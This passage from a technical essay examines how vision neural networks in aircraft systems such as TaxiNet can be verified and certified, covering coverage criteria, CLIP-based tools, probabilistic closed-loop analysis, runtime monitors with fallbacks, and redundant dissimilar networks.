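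In the tiny network from the previous section, two tests are enough for 100% neuron coverage of the hidden layers. The input (0, −1) turns on neurons a and c, and (0, 1) turns on b and d. But neither input turns on a and b together, and the network gives different classes to different inputs only in the region where both are on. Neural MC/DC is stricter and requires, for example, showing that a affects c. A tester could do this with (1, 0) and (0, 1), because a and c switch off between them while b stays at 1. But the network's requirements don't include a affecting c, so meeting the criterion gives no information about whether the network does its job.

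Agogino and colleagues also consider it unclear whether covering the parts of a network adequately tests its functions, important input features, corner cases or misbehaviour. Neuron coverage doesn't provide the correct answer to each new test either, and labelling the tests by hand is expensive.

Rule-based coverage counts activation rules instead of neurons. A test suite that satisfies many rules has exercised many of the patterns that lead to an output. In their 2025 tool paper, Gopinath and colleagues also propose using the rules to generate the expected answers for unlabelled tests. This saves labour, but if a rule is wrong, the network will pass the test by making the same mistake. The rules also cannot reveal a function that the network never learned.

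Feature-based coverage measures which conditions the images show, so it comes closest to testing against requirements. It was useful on TaxiNet even before any rules had been mined. After labelling their 450 images, the researchers could see that none showed night, poor visibility or any weather other than cloud, and that the only objects on the runway were lights. Counting active neurons would not have revealed these gaps. The main drawback is that the images must be labelled first.

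### Using language and vision models to close the gap

Mavridou and colleagues propose using AI to reduce that cost. Their framework has two parts: REACT, which works on the requirements, and SemaLens, which works on images and perception networks.

REACT starts with a requirement in ordinary English. A large language model rewrites it as several candidates in restricted English, whose grammar allows only one reading of each sentence. The example requires an experimental NASA rover, once it is navigating a path, to keep moving and complete the segment by reaching a traffic cone. It is unclear, for instance, whether a rover complies if it strays from the path but still reaches the cone. REACT would show an engineer scenarios on which the candidates disagree, and the engineer would accept or reject each scenario until only one candidate remained.

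FRET, a NASA tool for writing formal requirements, would then translate that candidate into temporal logic, a notation for how events must follow one another. Other modules would look for conflicts between requirements and generate tests, each linked to the requirement it came from.

SemaLens converts the rover formula into an automaton, a simple program that updates its state after every image. Each update depends on whether the rover is on the path and whether it has encountered the cone. CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, compares the image with a caption for each condition. If the similarity score is above 0.4, SemaLens treats the condition as true. In the example sequence, the monitor returns True from the third image onward.

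The result depends on the threshold. If a distant cone scores 0.39, the automaton registers no cone. The requirement also sets no deadline, so the monitor cannot distinguish a rover that has stopped halfway from one that is still on its way. Formalizing the requirement has made it precise, but an engineer would still have to notice that it needs a time limit.

SemaLens would use the same comparison to measure semantic coverage. An image covers "rain" if its similarity to a caption about rain exceeds a user-chosen threshold, so developers could see which conditions are missing from an unlabelled dataset. Another module would generate images for the missing cases. Mavridou and colleagues call their work a "research idea paper" and report no evaluation. They give no error rate for the 0.4 threshold and do not say how often the language model's candidates include the meaning the engineer intended.

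### Results from the 2025 case study

There is more evidence for the debugging part of SemaLens, which builds on *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* by Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025). They studied ResNet18, an image classifier, on everyday pictures in ten classes such as trucks, ships and dogs. They divided the network into an encoder, which turns a picture into 512 numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into a label. They then fitted a linear map from the encoder's numbers to the ones CLIP uses.

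The map helps them work out whether an error arose in ResNet18's encoder or its head. They use pictures that ResNet18 misclassifies but CLIP gets right, and pass ResNet18's numbers for each picture to CLIP through the map. If CLIP then fails too, the encoder has probably lost the relevant information. If CLIP still gives the right label, the fault is probably in the head. ResNet18 misclassified 163 of 5,000 test pictures, and CLIP classified 145 of those correctly. Hu and colleagues attributed 61 of the 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head.

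To test the method, they damaged the network by randomising some of its weights. When they damaged the encoder, the method attributed the fault to the encoder 4,271 times and to the head 405 times. When they damaged the head, it attributed the fault to the head 4,571 times and to the encoder 101 times. But when they damaged only one particular block of the encoder, it attributed the fault to the head 3,064 times and to the encoder 1,183 times. The method can therefore distinguish large faults in the encoder from large faults in the head, but it isn't reliable for smaller parts.

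They also compared concepts, for instance by checking whether a truck picture was closer to "wheels" than to "tail". The trucks with encoder errors often failed comparisons involving wheels or text, and developers could use these failures to decide what kind of pictures to add. However, there were only eight such trucks.

The results for detecting errors during operation are harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues report a detection accuracy of about 80% for misclassifications, but the total in their results table is 16.3%. The rates for individual classes range from 50% to 100%, so no weighted average of them could be 16.3%, and Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The class rates are also very uncertain, because the test used a quarter of the 163 errors, or about four pictures per class.

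CLIP itself also limits the approach. Its robust accuracy was only 14.8% when Hu and colleagues changed the brightness of the pictures. Aircraft cameras must work in low sun, at dusk and over wet concrete. Engineers most need to check the network in these conditions, but a tool that fails when the light changes would be least dependable in them.

### Qualifying the assisting models

Developers who want certification credit for the output of such models have to show that the models can be trusted. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, provides the guidance for conventional tools. A developer must qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The requirements are stricter for a tool that could introduce an error into the aircraft's software than for one that could only fail to detect an error. Mavridou and colleagues do not discuss tool qualification.

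The case for REACT is easier to make because a person checks the language model's work. If that review counts as verification, the model may not need qualification. The engineer would need to compare the final formal requirement with the original intent as well as review the differences between candidates, because if every candidate omits the same condition, the scenarios on which they disagree will not reveal the omission. The conventional programs that analyse the requirement could be qualified in the usual way.

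SemaLens is harder to qualify. If a developer relied on it to show that a dataset covers rain at dusk, and nobody looked at the images, qualification would require stating what the tool must do and showing that it does it. Nobody can define "recognise rain at dusk" in pixels, which was also the problem with the original requirement for the perception network. The developer could measure CLIP's errors on a labelled sample, but would need to know that the sample covers the relevant conditions, which is what the tool was supposed to establish. If people inspected all the images instead, the tool would need no qualification but would save much less work.

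DO-330 would not help with a vision-language model that monitors a network during flight, because the model would be part of the airborne system and would face the same certification problem as the network it monitors.

### Whether the network needs to be traceable at all

Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, by contrast, calls traceability objectives "irrelevant" for machine learning in the slides *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023). He argues that neither the layers, neurons and weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices that engineers could trace to particular requirements. He asks instead how to show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour.

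The work on neuron rules can still be useful. Cofer lists property inference, and coverage based on patterns of neuron decisions, among the tools for trustworthy machine learning. He values them as ways of examining behaviour, which does not require each neuron to have its own requirement. For vision networks, he suggests measuring coverage over scenarios instead of pixels. Engineers would describe scenes in a scripting language and render them as images labelled from the script, so CLIP would not be needed to infer the labels. However, a simulator may leave out whatever causes the network to make errors in real life.

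Agogino and colleagues also describe links that bypass the neurons. Every requirement should refer to at least one parameter of the operational design domain, and each parameter should appear in at least one requirement. Developers can trace the data to those parameters and derive tests from the requirements. For TaxiNet, a requirement to work in rain would lead to the parameter "weather", then to the images labelled "rain", and then to their test results. None of the 450 labelled images had that label, so the trace would have stopped before reaching any test results.

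Cofer's objection is convincing for traceability as DO-178C defines it. In ordinary software, links between requirements and code expose any code that does not implement a requirement. Feature rules cannot do this for a network because they connect only some of its neurons to some features. Tracing through data and tests is more practical and can show which required conditions the developers never tested. It cannot rule out unintended behaviour either, since a network may respond to something in the images that nobody thought to label.

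## From network evidence to the safety of the whole aircraft system

Agogino and colleagues acknowledge that a network's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the aircraft is safe. Accuracy gives every wrong output the same weight, but a safety objective limits how often something harmful happens to the aircraft.

In 398 of TaxiNet's test images, the aircraft was far to the left of the centreline. The network placed it there in only 101 of them, an accuracy of 25%. In another 145 it reported "left" instead of "far left", which is harmless because the controller responds to both in the same way. In the remaining 152 it placed the aircraft on the centreline, which is a dangerous error. Distinguishing harmless errors from dangerous ones requires an analysis that includes the controller and the aircraft. Gopinath has worked on two methods for doing this with Păsăreanu, Ravi Mangal and others.

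### Calculating the chance of leaving the taxiway

The first method comes from *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, in which Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied Boeing's experimental system for keeping an aircraft on the centreline. After each estimate from TaxiNet, the controller steers left, right or straight ahead, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. They wanted to know how likely the aircraft was to stray more than 8 metres from the centreline, which would take it off the taxiway, or to turn more than 35 degrees from the centreline's direction.

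The camera and the network are too complex to model directly, so the researchers replaced both with a table of probabilities. They divided distance into five bands and heading into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. A confusion matrix records how often the network predicted each band for each true band. For example, the aircraft was pointing straight ahead in 7,035 images, and the network classified 4,748 of them as "straight", 2,139 as "left" and 148 as "right". The model therefore uses a probability of 0.304 for a "left" reading when the aircraft is pointing straight ahead.

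They combined these probabilities with simple step-by-step models of the controller and the aircraft. They then used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state. The size of the network does not affect this calculation, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

They also tested a runtime guard made of Prophecy rules for incorrect outputs. They extracted these rules from a separate set of images. If an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images.

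With the guard, PRISM gave lower probabilities of both kinds of failure. A short calculation from the published probabilities shows how this happens. If the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, one misreading makes the controller turn right and a second makes it turn right again, which takes the heading past 35 degrees.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance band correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
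| Heading band correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Chance of a needless first right turn | 26.6% | 23.7% |
| Chance that a second right turn follows | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Chance of both | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The guard improves accuracy by only a few percentage points but more than halves the chance of this failure. A 0.4% chance of failure within two steering commands would still be far too high for an aircraft in service.

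The probabilities are estimates from a finite number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final result, at levels from 95% to 99%. The intervals were narrower with the guard. This calculation was much slower, and they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. To reach four steps, they had to leave out every misreading that never occurred in the data. For instance, none of the 398 far-left images produced a reading of "right", but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. They checked this shortcut in one case, for three steps, and found that it made little difference.

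### When errors come together

The method assumes that the images are independent samples from a distribution that stays the same over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reading is wrong with probability 0.1, and two wrong readings in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, the chance that the next two readings are both wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But if a shadow across the taxiway causes the first error, it will probably still be there for the second image. If the second reading is wrong whenever the first is, the chance is 0.1, ten times as high.

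The guard has the same weakness. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the probability of aborting as about one in a million. This assumes that each new image has an independent chance of passing, but ten images of the same shadow could all fail.

In a later paper that Gopinath co-wrote, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured how much lasting conditions such as lighting matter. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and built a separate table of probabilities for each. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance of straying too far from the centreline over two stretches of 20 steps each, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

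| Lighting | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled: chosen afresh at every step | 30.7% |

The pooled figure corresponds to the earlier method and describes an aircraft that switches at random between day and night from one image to the next. It greatly overstates the risk in good light and understates it in the dark. An engineer with only this figure would not know that restricting the system to bright conditions removes most of the risk.

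Watson and colleagues also give a bound for cases where the order of the conditions is not known in advance. Suppose every stretch, whatever its lighting, has a failure probability of at most ε, and an aircraft that gets through one stretch is positioned well enough for the same limit to apply to the next. The probability of failure over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, so with ε at 1% and ten stretches, it is at most 9.6%.

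Separate tables account only for the conditions that somebody thought to distinguish. Within the bright set, the calculation still treats successive images as independent, so a single patch of shadow on a sunny taxiway would cause the same problem as before. In the slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu calls the first method an "average-case" analysis and argues that a system should be safe at least in the average case. On that view, a high computed probability is a good reason to reject a design, but a low one isn't enough to accept it. Agogino and colleagues also want evidence that the data represent real operation and that the probabilities accurately represent the network's behavior.

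### Working out what the network must get right

The second method, from *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), makes no assumption about how often the network is wrong. It leaves out the camera and network, allows any estimate to arrive at any time, and calculates which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. The result is called the "weakest assumption" because it rules out no more sequences than safety requires.

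They first checked that the controller keeps the aircraft safe when every estimate is correct. If it didn't, the controller would be at fault, and no network could fix that. They then traced backwards from the unsafe states to find the estimates that could lead there, and removed those.

The simplest version has three distance bands (left, centre and right) and three headings. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead. If an estimate causes a right turn, the aircraft moves into the right-hand band, pointing right. From there, going straight on would take it off the taxiway and another right turn would take its heading past the limit, so the next estimate must be one that causes a left turn. Three of the nine possible estimates do:

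- centre, pointing right
- right, pointing straight ahead
- right, pointing right

Only the last is accurate, but all three are safe.

Engineers can use this result as a test specification. For every labelled image in which the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the network passes if it gives any of the three estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that met all such conditions on every possible image would keep the modelled aircraft safe. Nobody can check every possible image, so in practice the conditions serve as tests, but they are closer to a safety requirement than an accuracy target is. The industry partner was using them to help work out requirements for the network.

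The assumption can also serve as a runtime monitor, which stops the system when an estimate violates it. The true position is unknown during operation, so Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated a stricter version that refers only to the sequence of estimates. For the three-band model, the monitor has seven states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft together. With 101 distance bands, and therefore 303 possible estimates, the monitor has 301 states and took about 82 seconds to generate. They confirmed with PRISM that the modelled aircraft never became unsafe with the monitor in place.

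However, the monitor stops the aircraft often. With the paper's misreading probabilities, there is about an 8% chance of a stop by the second estimate. Over longer runs, the probability of a stop approached 100% for both networks the team tested, although it rose much more slowly for the more accurate one. The monitor makes a poor network safe by stopping the aircraft, so the system's usefulness still depends on the network's accuracy.

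The guarantee depends on accurate models of the controller and the aircraft. It doesn't require representative images, which is an advantage over the first method. In the case study, the aircraft starts from a known position and responds to each command in only one way. The estimates determine the commands, so the monitor can in effect track the aircraft's position without the camera, which would hardly be needed to find the centreline if the movement model were that accurate. A real aircraft may drift in a crosswind or skid on wet concrete, and the monitor could then allow a command that takes it off the taxiway.

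A more realistic model would allow several possible responses to each command. The monitor would then have to be stricter, and there might be no sequence of estimates it could safely allow. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that an assumption based on estimates alone can be empty in this way.

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Gopinath co-wrote, compares these methods with others. One alternative is a "perception contract", which limits how far an estimate may be from the truth in each situation. Researchers fit the contract to data and prove that the aircraft is safe if the network's estimates stay within those limits. They have used this approach to find ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which an automated landing is safe. But checking the contract directly in flight would require the true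 position, which the network is there to estimate. Mitra and colleagues also warn that when an abstraction of the network comes from a fixed dataset, the assurance holds only within a narrow operational design domain.

### Monitors that look inside the network

The monitor from the second method checks only the network's outputs. The rules that link neuron values to features such as shadows can also serve as monitors and can reject an image before the controller acts on the estimate. Agogino and colleagues say that accepting images that satisfy the "centreline present" rule, or rejecting those that satisfy the "centreline absent" rule, ensures that the network stays within its operational design domain. This claim is too strong, at least for the second option, because the "centreline absent" rule misses most images without a centreline.

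Monitors of this kind are also hard to compare. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024), a replication study presented at the software-testing conference ISSTA, examined recent methods for judging whether a network's output is reliable when the right answer is unknown. The team had difficulty reproducing the published results even with the original researchers' code and data, and more difficulty applying the methods to anything else. The original papers also lacked clear measures of success, so the team built a common framework for testing the methods on the same benchmarks. An applicant who wanted certification credit for such a monitor would therefore need to test it on the aircraft's own network and data, since good published results on other networks would be weak evidence.

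### Why a monitor needs an assured fallback

A monitor can detect that the network's output is unsafe, but something else then has to control the aircraft. In the design Agogino and colleagues describe, a switch transfers control to the conventionally assured backup. Much of the safety argument therefore depends on parts that existing methods can assure.

The right backup depends on the situation. A taxiing aircraft can often brake, but one about to touch down cannot simply stop, so aborting is safe only if somebody has worked out what happens next. Păsăreanu suggests in her slides handing control to the pilot, which requires an attentive pilot with enough time to react. The backup must also work in the conditions that caused the alarm. If low sun has blinded the camera, a second system using the same camera won't help.

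A monitor can also raise false alarms. To avoid handing over control because of one bad image, R2U2, one of the monitoring tools in the NASA report, can wait to trigger the switch until a fault has lasted for a set time or occurred at more than a set rate. But in the three-band TaxiNet model, one wrong command can take an aircraft that has already turned right once off the taxiway, so a monitor that waited for a second bad reading would act too late. Engineers would have to choose the delay using a model of the whole system, and allow for the time the backup needs to recover.

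Some useful monitors are much simpler. The NASA report's examples for R2U2 include a rule that the taxiing system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30 local time. Checking this requires only a clock. TaxiNet performs badly in the dark, so such a rule might do more for safety than a sophisticated check, although it wouldn't help if a storm made it dark during those hours.

### Reaching level C through system architecture

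Konstantin Dmitriev, Johann Schumann (also a co-author of the NASA report) and Florian Holzapfel have taken a different route by working within the existing standards. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2021), they argue that a low-criticality (level D) system with a neural network can meet all the objectives of these standards if its developers accept certain restrictions on how they build it.

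With two more co-authors, they extended the work to level C in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023). Their case study is a system that detects and classifies airport signs in camera images. They use two redundant, deliberately dissimilar networks and additional controls on the data, instead of trying to trace requirements to individual neurons. Aviation engineers already use this kind of architecture for conventional equipment. If the function fails only when two independent parts fail together, the developer may be able to assure each part to a lower level than the whole function.

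This approach is closer to what an applicant could use today, because it relies on an argument that regulators already accept. It also avoids having to determine what a particular network has learned, which Gopinath's methods try to do. But it depends on the two networks failing independently, and different designs don't guarantee that. If neither network was trained on images of signs in low sun, both may misread the same sign at the same moment. The developer would have to test both networks on the same difficult images and count how often they fail together.
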